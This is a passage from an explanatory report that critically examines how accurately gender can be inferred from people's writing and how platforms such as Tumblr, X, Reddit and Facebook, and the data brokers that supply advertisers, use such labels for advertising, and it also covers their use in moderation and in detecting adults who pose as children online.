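A confidence threshold also fails to catch people whose writing strongly resembles that of the other gender. The classifier mislabelled 12% of all users, so it probably labelled many of the women it rated least female as male, some of them with high confidence. Raising the threshold removes the doubtful cases but leaves some of these women mislabelled.

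### How much the person has written

Classifiers do worse with fewer posts. *Gender Prediction Using Limited Twitter Data* (Burghoorn, de Boer and Raaijmakers, 2020) measured how much worse, using 720 Dutch Twitter users. The researchers took a version of BERT pretrained on Dutch text and trained it further on tweets with gender labels, using only the text. BERT is an earlier and much smaller language model than today's LLMs.

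They reported F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Before the classifier began to abstain, the female label had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.80 on the forum of 700 men and 300 women, so its F1 was 0.71.

| Tweets per person | Average F1 |
|---|---|
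| 20 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.83 |

Most of the gain came between 50 and 100 tweets. The smaller steps may be noise, because the researchers tested on ten groups of 72 people and the scores typically varied by 0.05 to 0.10 between groups. They also trained each version on the same number of tweets per person as they tested it on, so the 20-tweet version had less data for both training and prediction. A classifier trained on long histories might score higher on someone who has written only 20 tweets.

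When a user has written little, other signals can help a classifier guess their gender. Bamman and colleagues added the gender of each user's connections to their classifier. With no text, connections gave 63% accuracy, compared with 56% for labelling everyone male. With 1,000 words per user, connections no longer improved accuracy, but more text still did. A platform guessing the gender of someone who is new or rarely posts is therefore likely to learn more from names and contacts than from posts.

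### What the person writes about

Many of the words a classifier relies on indicate a topic. The men in Bamman and colleagues' data mentioned named people, teams and products about 30% more often than the women did. But when the researchers had a program group users by vocabulary, without using gender, the people who often mentioned names were those who discussed sport, politics or technology. Most of them were men, but the women in those groups mentioned names about as often as the rest of their group, and much more often than men did on average.

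A classifier trained on ordinary tweets may learn to treat a basketball team's name as a sign that the author is a man. On a basketball forum, where everyone mentions teams, the name no longer separates men from women, but it still makes the classifier more likely to label every member male, including the women.

A program trained on one platform can lose accuracy on another, because the topics, length of posts and writing habits can all differ. The loss can be large. Koppel and colleagues' program did barely better than chance when they moved it between fiction and non-fiction. The PAN competitions of 2017 to 2019 used Twitter for both training and testing, so their scores do not measure the loss from changing platforms.

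Results also vary between communities on the same platform. *Hidden Signals in Language* used more than a million Reddit comments to test how well simple classifiers could infer gender, age, country and personality type within individual subreddits. The labels came from users' flair. An existing language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained logistic regression and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) on those numbers.

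They reported the average gain in macro F1 over always guessing the more common label, which they call lift. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The forum of 700 men and 300 women shows how it works:

| | F1 for women | F1 for men | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labelled male | 0 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Classifier right for 80% of each gender | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
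| Lift | | | 0.37 |

For gender, the average lift in macro F1 was 0.25, the highest of the seven traits tested. In a community with equal numbers of women and men, always guessing one gender gives a macro F1 of 0.33. A lift of 0.25 raises this to about 0.59, or roughly 59% accuracy if the classifier misclassifies women and men equally often. In a less balanced community, the same lift would give a higher macro F1. The result is modest, although guessing from a single comment is much harder than guessing from 100 tweets.

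Even this average is probably too favourable for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers first ran trials on smaller samples and dropped combinations of subreddit and trait that did little better than the simple guess.

They also do not describe how they divided the comments into training and test data. If they did so at random, comments by the same person could be in both. Suppose one woman wrote 2,000 of a subreddit's comments. A classifier trained on half of them could learn to associate her favourite subjects with the female label, and would then do well on the other half because she wrote about the same subjects there. This would not make it any better at guessing the gender of a newcomer. Putting all of each author's comments in either the training data or the test data would prevent this problem.

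Lift varied widely between communities. Across all traits, it ranged from 0.02 for one personality trait in r/ftm, a forum for transgender men, to 0.44 for being under 25 in r/bipolar. Gender was hard to infer in r/Canada and in r/ENFJ, a forum for people of one personality type. The researchers were surprised that subreddits about feminism did not give strong results for gender either. Inference worked well across traits in subreddits about money, partly because people there describe themselves outright, as in "I'm a single male".

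### People who don't write like the majority

Some people are hard to label however much they write and whatever the topic. Nguyen and colleagues used their online guessing game to estimate how many such people there are. They randomly chose 200 Dutch Twitter users from their test data, replaced any names in the tweets with similar ones and removed the links.

Players made 41,989 usable guesses, about 210 for each Twitter user. Those who guessed at least seven times were right 71% of the time on average. They saw the correct answer after every guess but did not improve with practice. A word-counting classifier trained on other users was right 69% of the time. The players' majority vote was right for 84% of the users.

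The majority was wrong about 32 of the 200 people. More players would hardly have helped, because with about 210 guesses per person, random variation had mostly averaged out. The classifier was also wrong about 21 of the 32. The researchers conclude from this that between 10.5% and 16% of the users did not write in the way that the crowd associates with their sex, and they question whether a program could do much better from text alone. Some of the 32 may instead have been mislabeled, since annotators assigned the reference labels. GPT-4's 90% accuracy suggests there was room for improvement, though it had 100 tweets per person rather than 20 to 40.

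Players often disagreed about a user's gender, which suggests that men and women do not write in two distinct ways. Some users were easy to guess. For example, 96% of players recognised that a 15-year-old girl who posted hearts and stretched-out greetings was female. But for the other users, the share of players who guessed correctly varied across the whole range, with no gap between easy and difficult cases. Only 46% recognised that a 40-year-old user was female when she joked that she, like the Dutch cabinet, had fallen flat on her face.

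Players were less certain about the gender of older women than of younger women. The researchers suggest that older women emphasise sides of themselves other than gender in their tweets. But the classifier's confidence was not significantly related to age, so the players' uncertainty may have come more from their expectations than from a lack of information in the tweets.

Bamman and colleagues grouped people by vocabulary, and their results help explain why an average describes some people badly. Of the 17 groups they report, 14 were at least 60% one gender, so vocabulary and gender are clearly related. But women and men each had several typical ways of writing, and some went against the overall trend. On average, women used fewer standard dictionary words than men, yet the group with the highest share of women, at 90%, used more of them than the average man. Women also used slightly more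 spellings like "nah" and "lol", with 3.6 per 100 words compared with 3.4 for men. In one mostly male group, whose vocabulary included features of African-American English, the rate was 11.2.

In total, 1,242 men belonged to mostly female groups and 1,052 women to mostly male ones, roughly 18% of the users in this part of the study, which had equal numbers of men and women. A classifier may still get these people right, because it weighs thousands of words and some of them may indicate the correct gender. But the researchers describe them as particularly challenging cases for machine learning. They also object to treating these users as noise, since their language fits the people they associate with.

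A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide for someone whose posts don't fit the usual pattern for their gender. If a man often mentions his husband, for example, the program may label him a woman, and more posts may only increase its confidence in the wrong label.

### Good enough for a group

Researchers who defend gender inference often argue that they don't need to be right about any one person. Cesare and colleagues make this case for public health, where researchers use social media to study topics such as vaccination and smoking but rarely know who is posting. Estimating the share of women in a sample lets researchers give the under-represented group more weight.

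The count of men and women in a group can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues' 200 users were 98 men and 102 women. The players' majority vote mislabelled 16 men and 16 women, so its totals were still correct. The classifier mislabelled 62 people, nearly a third, but it labelled 110 users as women, which overstated their share by only four percentage points.

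Errors cancelled so neatly there because the two groups were almost the same size. On the forum of 700 men and 300 women, the classifier labels 38% of members female when the true share is 30%. A researcher who knows its error rates can correct this. If w is the true share of women, the share labelled female is:

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

Setting this equal to 0.38 gives w = 0.30, the right answer, even though all 200 wrong labels are still in place.

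The estimate also becomes more accurate as the group grows. If the classifier's errors are independent, chance typically shifts the corrected share by about 2 percentage points on a forum of 1,000 people and by about 0.2 points on one of 100,000. The classifier has a 20% chance of mislabeling any given member on either forum.

Comparisons between groups need a correction too. Suppose 60% of the forum's women and 40% of its men support a new rule. Among people labelled female, 53% support it, because 140 of them are men. Among those labelled male, 42% support it, so the measured gap is 11 points when the real gap is 20.

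These corrections work only if the error rates are right for the forum in question. If the classifier is right for only 70% of each gender there but the researcher assumes 80%, the corrected share of women comes out at 37% instead of 30%. A larger forum would not reduce this error. The researcher would have to ask some members their gender and measure the error rates again. Error rates can also differ between women and men, so the researcher needs a separate rate for each.

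This correction doesn't work for a decision about one person. The researcher can subtract the expected number of mistakes from a total without knowing who was mislabelled, but a decision about a member has to use that member's label. If the forum opened a women-only section to everyone labelled female, it would let in 140 men and shut out 60 women. Knowing that the forum is 30% female would not help a moderator identify any of the mislabelled members.

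How much this matters depends on how the label is used. An advertiser that shows an ad to the 380 people labelled female reaches an audience that is 63% women, compared with 30% if it chose members at random.

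## How do platforms use inferred gender to sell advertising?

A platform that can raise the share of women in an audience from 30% to 63% can sell that targeting to advertisers, even if more than a third of its female labels are wrong. Some platforms infer gender themselves from what people write and do on the site. Advertisers can also buy gender labels from data brokers, companies that build profiles of people from sources such as the websites they visit.

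### How Tumblr built its audiences

Grbovic, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2015), in *Gender and Interest Targeting for Sponsored Post Advertising at Tumblr*, describe one platform's system in unusual detail. They worked for Yahoo, which then owned the blogging site Tumblr. Since 2012, brands had been able to pay for sponsored posts, which appear in users' feeds among posts from blogs they follow. But brands could not choose an audience by gender or interest, as they could on other platforms.

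Tumblr did not know its users' gender, because people signed up with only an email address, a username and confirmation of their age. To train a classifier, the engineers first needed reference labels, which they got from first names. Many users introduce themselves in the short description at the top of their blog, so the engineers searched these descriptions for ten phrases, such as "my name is", "the name's" and the Spanish "me llamo", and recorded the name that followed. "My name is" alone appeared 783,564 times. Editors checked the results and found that the program had picked out a valid name more than 95% of the time.

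The engineers then looked up each name in US records of baby names from 1880 to 2013. Each user's label was the share of babies with that name who were boys, so 1 meant certainly male and 0 certainly female. If 60% of the babies named Casey were boys, a user who wrote "my name is Casey" would get a label of 0.6. This method produced labels for about 564,000 female and 395,000 male users.

The program infers gender from a stated name, as in "my name is Emily", so the labels do not record declared gender. US records can also give the wrong gender for people from other countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in the United States, and the Italian phrase "mi chiamo" ("my name is") appeared 9,181 times.

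Next, the engineers built a profile of each user from public data:

- words from the blog's title and description
- words and tags from posts, including photo captions and the names of musicians in audio posts
- the blogs that the user followed, and those whose posts they liked or shared.

Grbovic and colleagues left out searches, clicks and visits to other blogs, which they considered sensitive. Their guesses about gender therefore combined text with public activity, and they do not report how well text alone would have worked.

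They built profiles for 81.8 million users. The average user had about 380 features out of 1.4 million distinct keywords. Most features were counts, which the program put on a logarithmic scale so that a few favourite subjects would not outweigh everything else. A tag used 100 times counted about seven times as much as a tag used once.

The classifier used logistic regression, the same method that gave Casey's invented post a 71% chance of being by a woman. The engineers trained it twice. In the first round, they added a penalty for every nonzero weight, which made the program discard most of the keywords. They then retrained it on the remaining keywords without the penalty, because this gave better results on new users.

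The program gave each user a score between 0 and 1, and the engineers could move the cut-off to suit an advertiser who wanted either a larger audience or a more reliable one.

Grbovic and colleagues trained the classifier on 70% of the labelled users and tested it on the rest, with the cut-off at 0.5:

| Inferred gender | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Male | 0.794 | 0.689 |

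About a fifth of the "male" labels and a fifth of the "female" labels were wrong, and the classifier missed nearly a third of the men. The four figures cannot all come from a test in which every user is either male or female and gets one of two labels, possibly because the reference labels were fractional. An overall accuracy cannot be calculated from them.

The test results may also overstate the system's accuracy. Every user in the test had given a name in their blog description, and the classifier's features included words from the description. Grbovic and colleagues do not mention removing the names. If they left them in, the classifier could sometimes use the same name that had produced the label. Most Tumblr users had not given a name in their description, so the classifier would have had less information about them.

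### What the check of 1,007 guesses can show

The engineers also tried to check the classifier on users without labels. They picked 1,007 of its guesses at random and asked editors to visit each blog and mark the guess as correct, wrong or "not sure".

| Inferred gender | Correct | Wrong | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 429 | 4 | 298 | 731 |
| Male | 144 | 5 | 127 | 276 |
| Total | 573 | 9 | 425 | 1,007 |

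The editors could reach a verdict on only 582 of the 1,007 blogs, and they found nine errors. Those 582 were presumably the easy ones, where the owner gave a name or posted a photo of themselves. Nobody knows how many of the other 425 guesses were right, so nine errors in 1,007 guesses doesn't establish an accuracy of 99%. If the classifier did no better than chance on those 425, it was right about 78% of the time overall, which is close to its precision in the first test.

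Even the 573 correct guesses are weaker evidence than they appear. The editors were asked to verify the classifier's guesses, and seeing those guesses may have made them more likely to agree. They also judged from the same blogs the classifier had used, so they recorded only the gender they perceived.

Grbovic and colleagues interpret the many "not sure" answers differently. They argue that if people often can't tell, a program that always gives an answer must be performing better than people. But the program had to guess even when the editors could abstain. Its guesses in those cases might be right, but they aren't evidence of skill if nobody can check them.

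The classifier also labelled 73% of these users female, compared with 59% of the users it was trained on. Women may have made up a larger share of the users who hadn't given their names, or the classifier may have been more likely to choose the female label when it had less information. The editors' verdicts don't show which explanation is right, because the editors were unsure about so many users with each label.

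Yahoo then retrained the classifier on all the labelled users and deployed it. The system scored users every day to infer the gender of new ones, and engineers retrained it regularly. In Yahoo's self-service tool, advertisers could choose an audience size and target users by gender, interests or both. The predictions covered the users responsible for more than 90% of daily activity on Tumblr.

Grbovic and colleagues report that users engaged 20% more with sponsored posts targeted by interest than with untargeted ones. Eight advertisers' campaigns ran in two versions at the same time, one targeted and one untargeted. The targeted versions got between 7% and 43% more likes, shares and follows, with the largest increase for a fashion campaign. They report no such test for gender, so their results don't show whether gender targeting made anyone more likely to respond to an ad.

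### Twitter's guess, and how users found out

Twitter began selling gender targeting in October 2012, three years before the Tumblr paper. Underwood announced it to marketers on the company's behalf in *Gender targeting for Promoted Products now available*. Marketers had often asked for the feature, but Twitter did not ask users for their gender. Underwood acknowledged that some people don't identify themselves by gender and that a company's account has no gender.

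Twitter guessed users' gender from public signals, and Underwood gave the examples of the name on a user's profile and the accounts the user follows. The announcement did not mention the words of tweets. Twitter may have used them too, but the launch is not evidence that a platform was selling guesses based on writing style.

According to Underwood, a panel of human testers found the predictions more than 90% accurate for Twitter's users worldwide. Twitter did not label users whose gender it could not predict reliably, so advertisers could not target them by gender, and the 90% applies only to the users it did label. Underwood did not say how many users Twitter labeled, how many accounts the testers checked, or how they decided whether a prediction was correct. If the testers judged from profiles, as Tumblr's editors did, they measured how often the predictions matched the gender they perceived.

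The claim is still believable. A year earlier, Burger and colleagues had reached 89.1% accuracy from full names alone, without excluding anyone. A company that could skip ambiguous names should have been able to do slightly better.

In 2017, Twitter added a settings page where users could see what the company had recorded about them, including their inferred gender. In a BuzzFeed News article, *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed*, Notopoulos described users' reactions. Some were angry that Twitter had assigned them a gender without asking. Notopoulos wrote that the discovery could upset transgender and gender-nonconforming people whether the guess was right or wrong.

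Users could change the label or write in their own description. Notopoulos considered this better than the practice at Google, which also inferred gender for advertising but at the time offered only "male", "female" and "rather not say". Facebook had let people write in their gender since 2015, and its profiles had always had a field for gender, so it had less need to guess.

Letting users correct the label also helps the platform, because a user who changes a wrong guess gives it a declared gender, which is worth more to advertisers than an inferred one. Users can correct the label only if they find the page that shows it.

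### What X does now

X, formerly Twitter, still infers gender. Its current summary of how it processes personal data lists interests, age and gender as examples of what it infers about an account. X uses these inferences to choose advertising, suggest accounts to follow, make recommendations and rank the posts in a user's timeline. The gender label began as a product for advertisers, but it can also affect which posts a person sees.

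The list of inputs is much longer than the two signals Twitter named in 2012. It includes:

- basic account details, contact information and settings
- public information, which presumably covers posts, profiles and follows
- answers to surveys
- the accounts that someone exchanges direct messages with
- location, links clicked, cookies and technical logs
- data from advertising partners and other companies.

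X lists the contents of direct messages as data for running the service, but for inferences it lists whom a user messages and not what the messages say. Bamman and colleagues found that the gender of a user's contacts predicted the user's own gender better than chance, even without any text. X does not say how much weight it gives each input when inferring gender, so a wrong label could come from a person's posts, their friends or a web page they once visited.

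For users in the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries, X also gives a legal basis for each use of their data. Every use in this table except the first draws on inferences X has already made.

| Use | Legal basis that X gives |
|---|---|
| Making inferences such as gender, for suggestions, advertising, recommendations and ranking | Legitimate interests |
| Showing ads on X based on data from X | Legitimate interests |
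| Measuring how well ads work | Legitimate interests |
| Personalising ads with a user's activity elsewhere and data from partners | Consent |
| Running the service | Contractual necessity |
| Security and preventing spam and abuse | Contractual necessity |

EU data protection law allows some processing without consent on the basis of legitimate interests, if the person's rights do not outweigh the purpose. Another legal basis, contractual necessity, covers processing a company needs to do to provide what the user signed up for. Whether these bases are sufficient is a separate legal question.

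X asks users for consent before it uses partners' data to personalise ads, but it infers their gender without asking, and it lists partners' data among the inputs. Users can review and change the inferred gender in their account data, as they could in 2017, but only after X has inferred it.

### How much advertisers want to know gender

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann and Tucker) cites an industry survey in which 61% of firms bought data on gender, second only to age at 76%. Gender can also affect the price of showing an ad. *Algorithmic Bias* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes younger women as a "prized demographic" who cost more to reach, so an ad meant equally for men and women was shown to fewer women.

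Most ads are nevertheless aimed at all genders. For *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses*, Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues (2022) paid 890 Facebook users in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded the ads in their feed. Between November 2020 and January 2021, it collected about 102,000 ads from 40,000 advertisers. For 45% of the ads, it also collected Facebook's explanation of whom the advertiser wanted to reach. Of these, 81.7% were aimed at all genders, 14.3% at women only, and the remaining 4% or so presumably at men only.

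These shares depend on who took part, and 65% of the participants were men, whom women-only ads could not reach. If women and men received equal numbers of ads per person, roughly two in five of the ads women saw excluded men, and about one in sixteen of the ads men saw excluded women. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that gender-targeted ads make up much more than 14.3% of the ads women see on Facebook.

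The study shows how often advertisers use gender, but not how often that gender was inferred. Facebook profiles have a gender field, so users probably declared many of the labels behind these ads. On a platform without such a field, the same advertisers could use only inferred gender.

### How accurate are the labels on sale?

An advertiser that buys an audience of men usually can't check who is in it. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested "male" audiences from 14 data brokers against the gender people had declared to Pureprofile, a company that pays its members to answer surveys. The data came from late 2016 and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

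The brokers based their labels mainly on web browsing, not on posts. For example, a broker could label someone female for visiting a site about make-up. Cookies, small files that websites store in a browser, let the brokers follow the same browser from site to site.

On average, 42.3% of the people a broker labelled male were men. This share ranged from 25.7% for the worst broker to 62.7% for the best, and only three of the 14 brokers exceeded 50%. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a broker's label was on average less reliable than a random guess, since about half the population is male.

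The 42.3% is the precision of the male label among Pureprofile's members, so it should be compared with the share of men among those members. If 35% of them were men, the labels were slightly better than choosing people at random, but if half were, the labels were worse than that. In either case, an advertiser who paid for an audience of men got one that was mostly women.

Shared devices explain some of the errors. A broker labels a browser, which several people may use. In households without children, 51.4% of the people labelled male were men, compared with 37.2% in households with children. This should be less of a problem when gender is inferred from posts, because most people write under their own account even on a shared computer. Platforms may therefore infer gender more accurately than brokers do, but advertisers can't use Twitter's 90% to judge labels from elsewhere.

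In later work with new data, Neumann and Tucker also found that data brokers were more likely to have accurate information about people who were richer or more educated, or who owned their home.

Advertisers can get better results by hiring a company that chooses both the targeting data and the websites where an ad appears. Neumann and colleagues asked six such companies to show a charity's ad to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. On average, 59% of the views came from that group, with a range of 40% to 72%. Men of that age made up about 26.5% of internet users, so the average campaign reached 2.2 times as many of them as an untargeted one would have.

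### Why advertisers tolerate the errors

Gender labels are worth buying if they lower an advertiser's cost of reaching each person it wants. That depends on how much the labels add to the price of an ad view and how much they raise the share of views that go to those people. A wrong label wastes one view, which typically costs less than two cents.

Neumann and colleagues collected typical prices for 1,000 views. The last two rows of the table show those prices divided by the share of views that reached men aged 25 to 54. That share was 26.5% without targeting and 59% with it.

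| | Banner ad | Video ad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 views, untargeted | $1.67 | $11.98 |
| 1,000 views, targeted | $4.20 | $18.90 |
| 1,000 views by the intended group, untargeted | $6.30 | $45.21 |
| 1,000 views by the intended group, targeted | $7.12 | $32.03 |

For cheap banner ads, targeting men cost more per man reached than showing the ad to everyone. For video ads, targeting cut the cost of reaching each man by 29%, even though 41% of the views did not reach men. The targeting data cost about $1.33 per 1,000 views in both cases, which roughly doubles the price of a cheap ad slot but adds little to the price of an expensive one.

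A platform that infers gender from its own records avoids most of these costs. It already has the posts and follows, and once a system like Tumblr's is running, labelling another user costs almost nothing. The platform can therefore profit from labels that would be too inaccurate to be worth buying from a broker.

The invented forum is an example of how a label's value relates to its accuracy. An advertiser wants to reach women on the forum, and the classifier is again right for 80% of women and 80% of men.

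| Women per 1,000 members | Share of female labels that are wrong | Women reached, compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 1.6 times as many |
| 300 | 37% | 2.1 times as many |
| 100 | 69% | 3.1 times as many |

The female label improves the advertiser's audience most on the forum where women are rare, which is also where the label is wrong most often. Showing an ad meant for women to everyone there wastes nearly all of the views, so even a poor label is a large improvement. But a person labelled female on that forum is more likely to be a man than a woman. An advertiser's willingness to pay for inferred gender is therefore not evidence that the label is right about any one person.

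Gender alone is also of limited use to advertisers. On a platform with equal numbers of women and men, a perfect label could at most double the share of an ad's viewers who are women, from half to all, and it wouldn't identify which of them want to buy anything. That may be why an advertiser selling running shoes would often rather know whether people run than what gender they are.

A mistake can harm the user as well as the advertiser. If Casey is a woman and the system labels her male, an advertiser of women's clothes loses one possible customer among thousands and will never know. Casey won't know which ads she missed either. That hardly matters when the ad is for clothes, but it would matter if the ad were for a job.

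### What companies say in 2026

Reddit says in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since July, that it infers "attributes such as age range, gender, and/or preferred language(s)". It bases these inferences on "the information we have about you". Elsewhere in the policy, that information includes posts, comments, votes, the communities someone joins, search terms and data from advertisers. Reddit doesn't specify which of these it uses to infer gender, though comments may be among them.

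Reddit's advertisers apparently can't use the inferred label directly. According to Reddit's *Demographics*, a guide for advertisers, gender targeting relies on the gender a user sets in their profile. Reddit opened this information to advertisers in 2023. Users who had already stated their gender could withdraw it by selecting "I prefer not to say", according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit is updating its gender identity and ads policies*. The policy's sentence about inference makes no exception for people who did so.

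Reddit recommends gender targeting for making people aware of a brand, not for getting them to buy something. It also bars advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from using the feature. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports that Facebook had earlier agreed to a similar ban in a lawsuit settlement.

Since October 2025, Reddit has been changing how the feature works for new campaigns that also use automated targeting, in which Reddit's software looks for a suitable audience. These campaigns can now reach people who match either the chosen gender or the software's selection. A man may therefore see an ad aimed at women even if Reddit hasn't mistaken him for a woman.

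Google tells advertisers in *About demographic targeting* that they can reach people who are "likely to be" of a particular gender, age range, parental status or household income, which suggests that the targeting relies partly on guesses. Google says it may also use demographic details from people's Google accounts, and that users can opt out of personalised ads. It promises not to show ads based on sensitive information such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health, but does not include gender among its examples.

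Facebook, owned by Meta, can direct an ad towards one gender even when the advertiser hasn't asked it to. In help pages from 2021 that Chouaki and colleagues quote, Facebook explained that it showed each ad to the people in the chosen audience who were most likely to respond. In its example, a hair salon chose to target women aged 20 to 60, and Facebook looked for the women in that group who were most likely to be interested, based partly on "posts or comments they make".

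If the salon had selected all genders, Facebook would still have looked for likely customers. If most of them were women, the audience would have been mostly female even if no program had assigned anyone a gender. Two-thirds of the ads that Chouaki and colleagues could examine specified nothing narrower than age, gender, location and language, which left Facebook to decide much of who saw them.

Chatbots can work the same way, using far more personal text. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for users of its free plan and cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads based on the current conversation and basic context such as location and language. If a user has personalised ads switched on, it can also use their past conversations, details saved in ChatGPT's memory and their responses to earlier ads. Advertisers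 receive total views and clicks but not the conversations.

OpenAI does not mention gender on that page. It does predict age so that people under 18 don't see ads, using signals that include the general topics a person discusses. It could probably estimate gender in a similar way, but may have little reason to. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help choose a wedding dress gives an advertiser a better clue than a gender label would. The ad could be equally relevant to a bride, her father or a man who wants to wear the dress.

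## How could inferred gender help moderators protect users?

Researchers have proposed using gender inference to detect abusive posts and to expose people who lie about who they are. It could also help check whether moderators treat men and women alike. But a wrong gender label can do more harm in moderation than in advertising, where an ad shown to the wrong person loses the advertiser less than two cents. If a moderator relies on a wrong label, someone could lose their account, or a child could go on talking to an adult who is posing as a girl.

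### Does the author's gender help to detect abuse?

Researchers have tested whether inferred gender helps a classifier detect sexist and racist tweets, and the gain was close to zero. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets by hand as sexist, racist or neither. They trained a logistic classifier on short runs of characters from the tweets and from the authors' profile descriptions. Adding each author's gender raised its F1 score from 73.89 to 73.93 out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

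Waseem and Hovy identified users' gender from known first names in usernames and profiles, and from clues such as pronouns and titles, rather than inferring it from the tweets. They found a gender for only about half of the users. Men made up 50.2% of the users who had posted sexist tweets and 50.9% of those who had posted nothing hateful. Because these shares were so similar, gender could hardly help the classifier tell the two groups apart. The racist tweets couldn't be used to tell whether gender helps either, because all 1,972 of them came from nine people.

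The researchers had expected information about users to help, but they did not expect much from gender because the shares were so similar. They also noted that gender was hard to use when they could not identify it for so many people. They had identified only about 2% of the users as women. Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, went back to the tweets that were still online and used other lists of names. They found a gender for 64% of the users, with only somewhat more men than women, so the first method had probably missed most of the women.

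Even with better coverage, Unsvåg and Gambäck found no correlation in English, Portuguese or German between hateful text and the traits of the people who posted it. Adding certain facts about users to the text improved their classifier slightly. Data on whom users followed and who followed them helped most consistently.

Another objection, one of principle, is that a system like this judges a post by who wrote it. Suppose a classifier gives one of Casey's posts a 45% chance of being abusive, based on the words alone, and the platform removes anything above 50%. If the classifier has learned that men post more abuse, it might raise the score of every post by a man, which would bring this one to 55%. The platform would then remove the post if it took Casey for a man and leave the same post up if it took Casey for a woman. A man who has never abused anyone would face a stricter rule because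 of what other men post, and so would a woman the system had labelled male.

*Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, asks researchers to consider whether they profile people by identity traits such as gender or only by their online behaviour, whether users can see how they have been profiled, and whether the purpose is to act against them. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, argue that information about users and their communities can help to explain a system's decisions as well as improve them. This is easier to accept for behaviour than for gender, because a user can dispute having sent the same insult to 40 people but cannot dispute a judgement that they write like a man.

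The best argument for using gender is that a word's meaning can depend on who says it. Waseem and Hovy's strongest clues to sexism included fragments of "bitch" and "girl", and a woman might use either word affectionately to a friend. But the conversation usually shows whether two people are friends, including when they are men. I doubt any platform would find a gain of 0.04 points worth the unfairness.

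### Finding adults who pose as children

Some adults pose as children online to groom real children, which means winning their trust in order to abuse them sexually. Age is the main thing to check, but gender can help because most offenders are men. If a user claims to be a 14-year-old girl but the messages look like a man's, a moderator has a reason to look closer. Inferred gender doesn't help when a man poses as a boy, because the claimed and inferred genders match.

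Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh (2011), in *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks*, tested the idea on Netlog, a Belgian social network popular with teenagers. They had 1.5 million posts in Flemish Dutch, averaging 12 words or symbols each, and the age and gender that each author had declared. Their classifier used only the text of a single post:

| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
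|---|---|---|
| Under 16 or 16 and over | 71.3% | 50% |
| Under 16 or 18 and over | 80.8% | 50% |
| Under 16 or 25 and over | 88.2% | 50% |
| Girl under 16, boy under 16, woman of 25 or over, man of 25 or over | 66.3% | 25% |

The 88.2% figure excludes everyone aged 16 to 24, the group hardest to tell from younger teenagers. In the last task, most of the classifier's mistakes were about gender. The detailed results, added together, show that it got the age group right for about 89% of posts and the gender right for about 73%. It labelled about 12% of the men's posts as written by children.

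None of these men was known to be pretending to be a child. Peersman and colleagues assumed that nearly all the profiles were honest, so they measured how well a program can recognise adults who write like adults. They said they still had to test the program on real offenders, and were working with the police to collect messages from closed cases.

In a follow-up, *Text-Based Age and Gender Prediction for Online Safety Monitoring*, van de Loo, De Pauw and Daelemans (2016) combined all the posts they had from each of 86,610 Netlog users. Gender accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 59% for labelling everyone female. The classifier correctly identified 80% of the female users but only 53% of the male ones. This suits moderation poorly, because the person moderators need to catch is usually a man who claims to be a girl. When the researchers used equal numbers of men and women, the classifier identified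 73% of the men but only 66% of the women, so it would have raised more false alarms about real girls.

Impostors who try to sound like girls should be harder to catch than these men were. Van de Loo and colleagues hoped that short sequences of characters would help, because they reflect habits that people don't notice in their own writing. But *Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets* (2022), which considers author profiling for cybercrime investigations, reports that early work on deliberately deceptive text was not encouraging. That study also had no verified data on offenders and used posts from ordinary forums instead. An impostor today can also ask an LLM to rewrite his messages in the style of a teenage girl.

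### The Isis project

Researchers on the Isis project at Lancaster University in England built a tool that estimated age and gender from chat messages. According to *Software developers tackle child grooming on the net* (2010), the tool correctly identified whether a child or an adult had written a chat in 47 of 50 cases, even when the adult was posing as a child. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for gender. The adults were also taking part in an experiment, so they may not have pretended as carefully as someone with a reason to hide.

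About 350 pupils at a school in Cumbria took part, and only 18% realised when they were chatting with an adult. This figure may not be comparable with the software's 94%, because it seems to cover only chats with adults. A pupil who assumed every stranger was a teenager would be wrong in all of those chats but right in every chat with a real teenager.

Lancaster University's *Child Protection in a Digital World* lists live trials of the tool with police in Kent, Lancashire and Merseyside between 2010 and 2012, and with London's Metropolitan Police in 2013. Canada's federal police then licensed it. Participants in the trials said it worked accurately on real data and saved a lot of manual work. But the university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its research, and it includes no error rates.

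Scientific American's *Pedophile-Proof Chat Rooms?* reported that the project's leader, Awais Rashid, had originally planned monitoring tools for the operators of chat rooms and social networks to install. Lancaster's later account names police forces as users but no platform. It also describes an app, Child Defence, which had been downloaded over 1,000 times. Lancaster University's *Child Protection* explains that pupils in the experiments had asked for a tool of their own, and that the app let children check the age and gender of the person they were chatting with. A false alarm might end a friendship, but wrongly confirming that a stranger is a 13-year-old girl could be much worse, because the child would then trust the stranger more.

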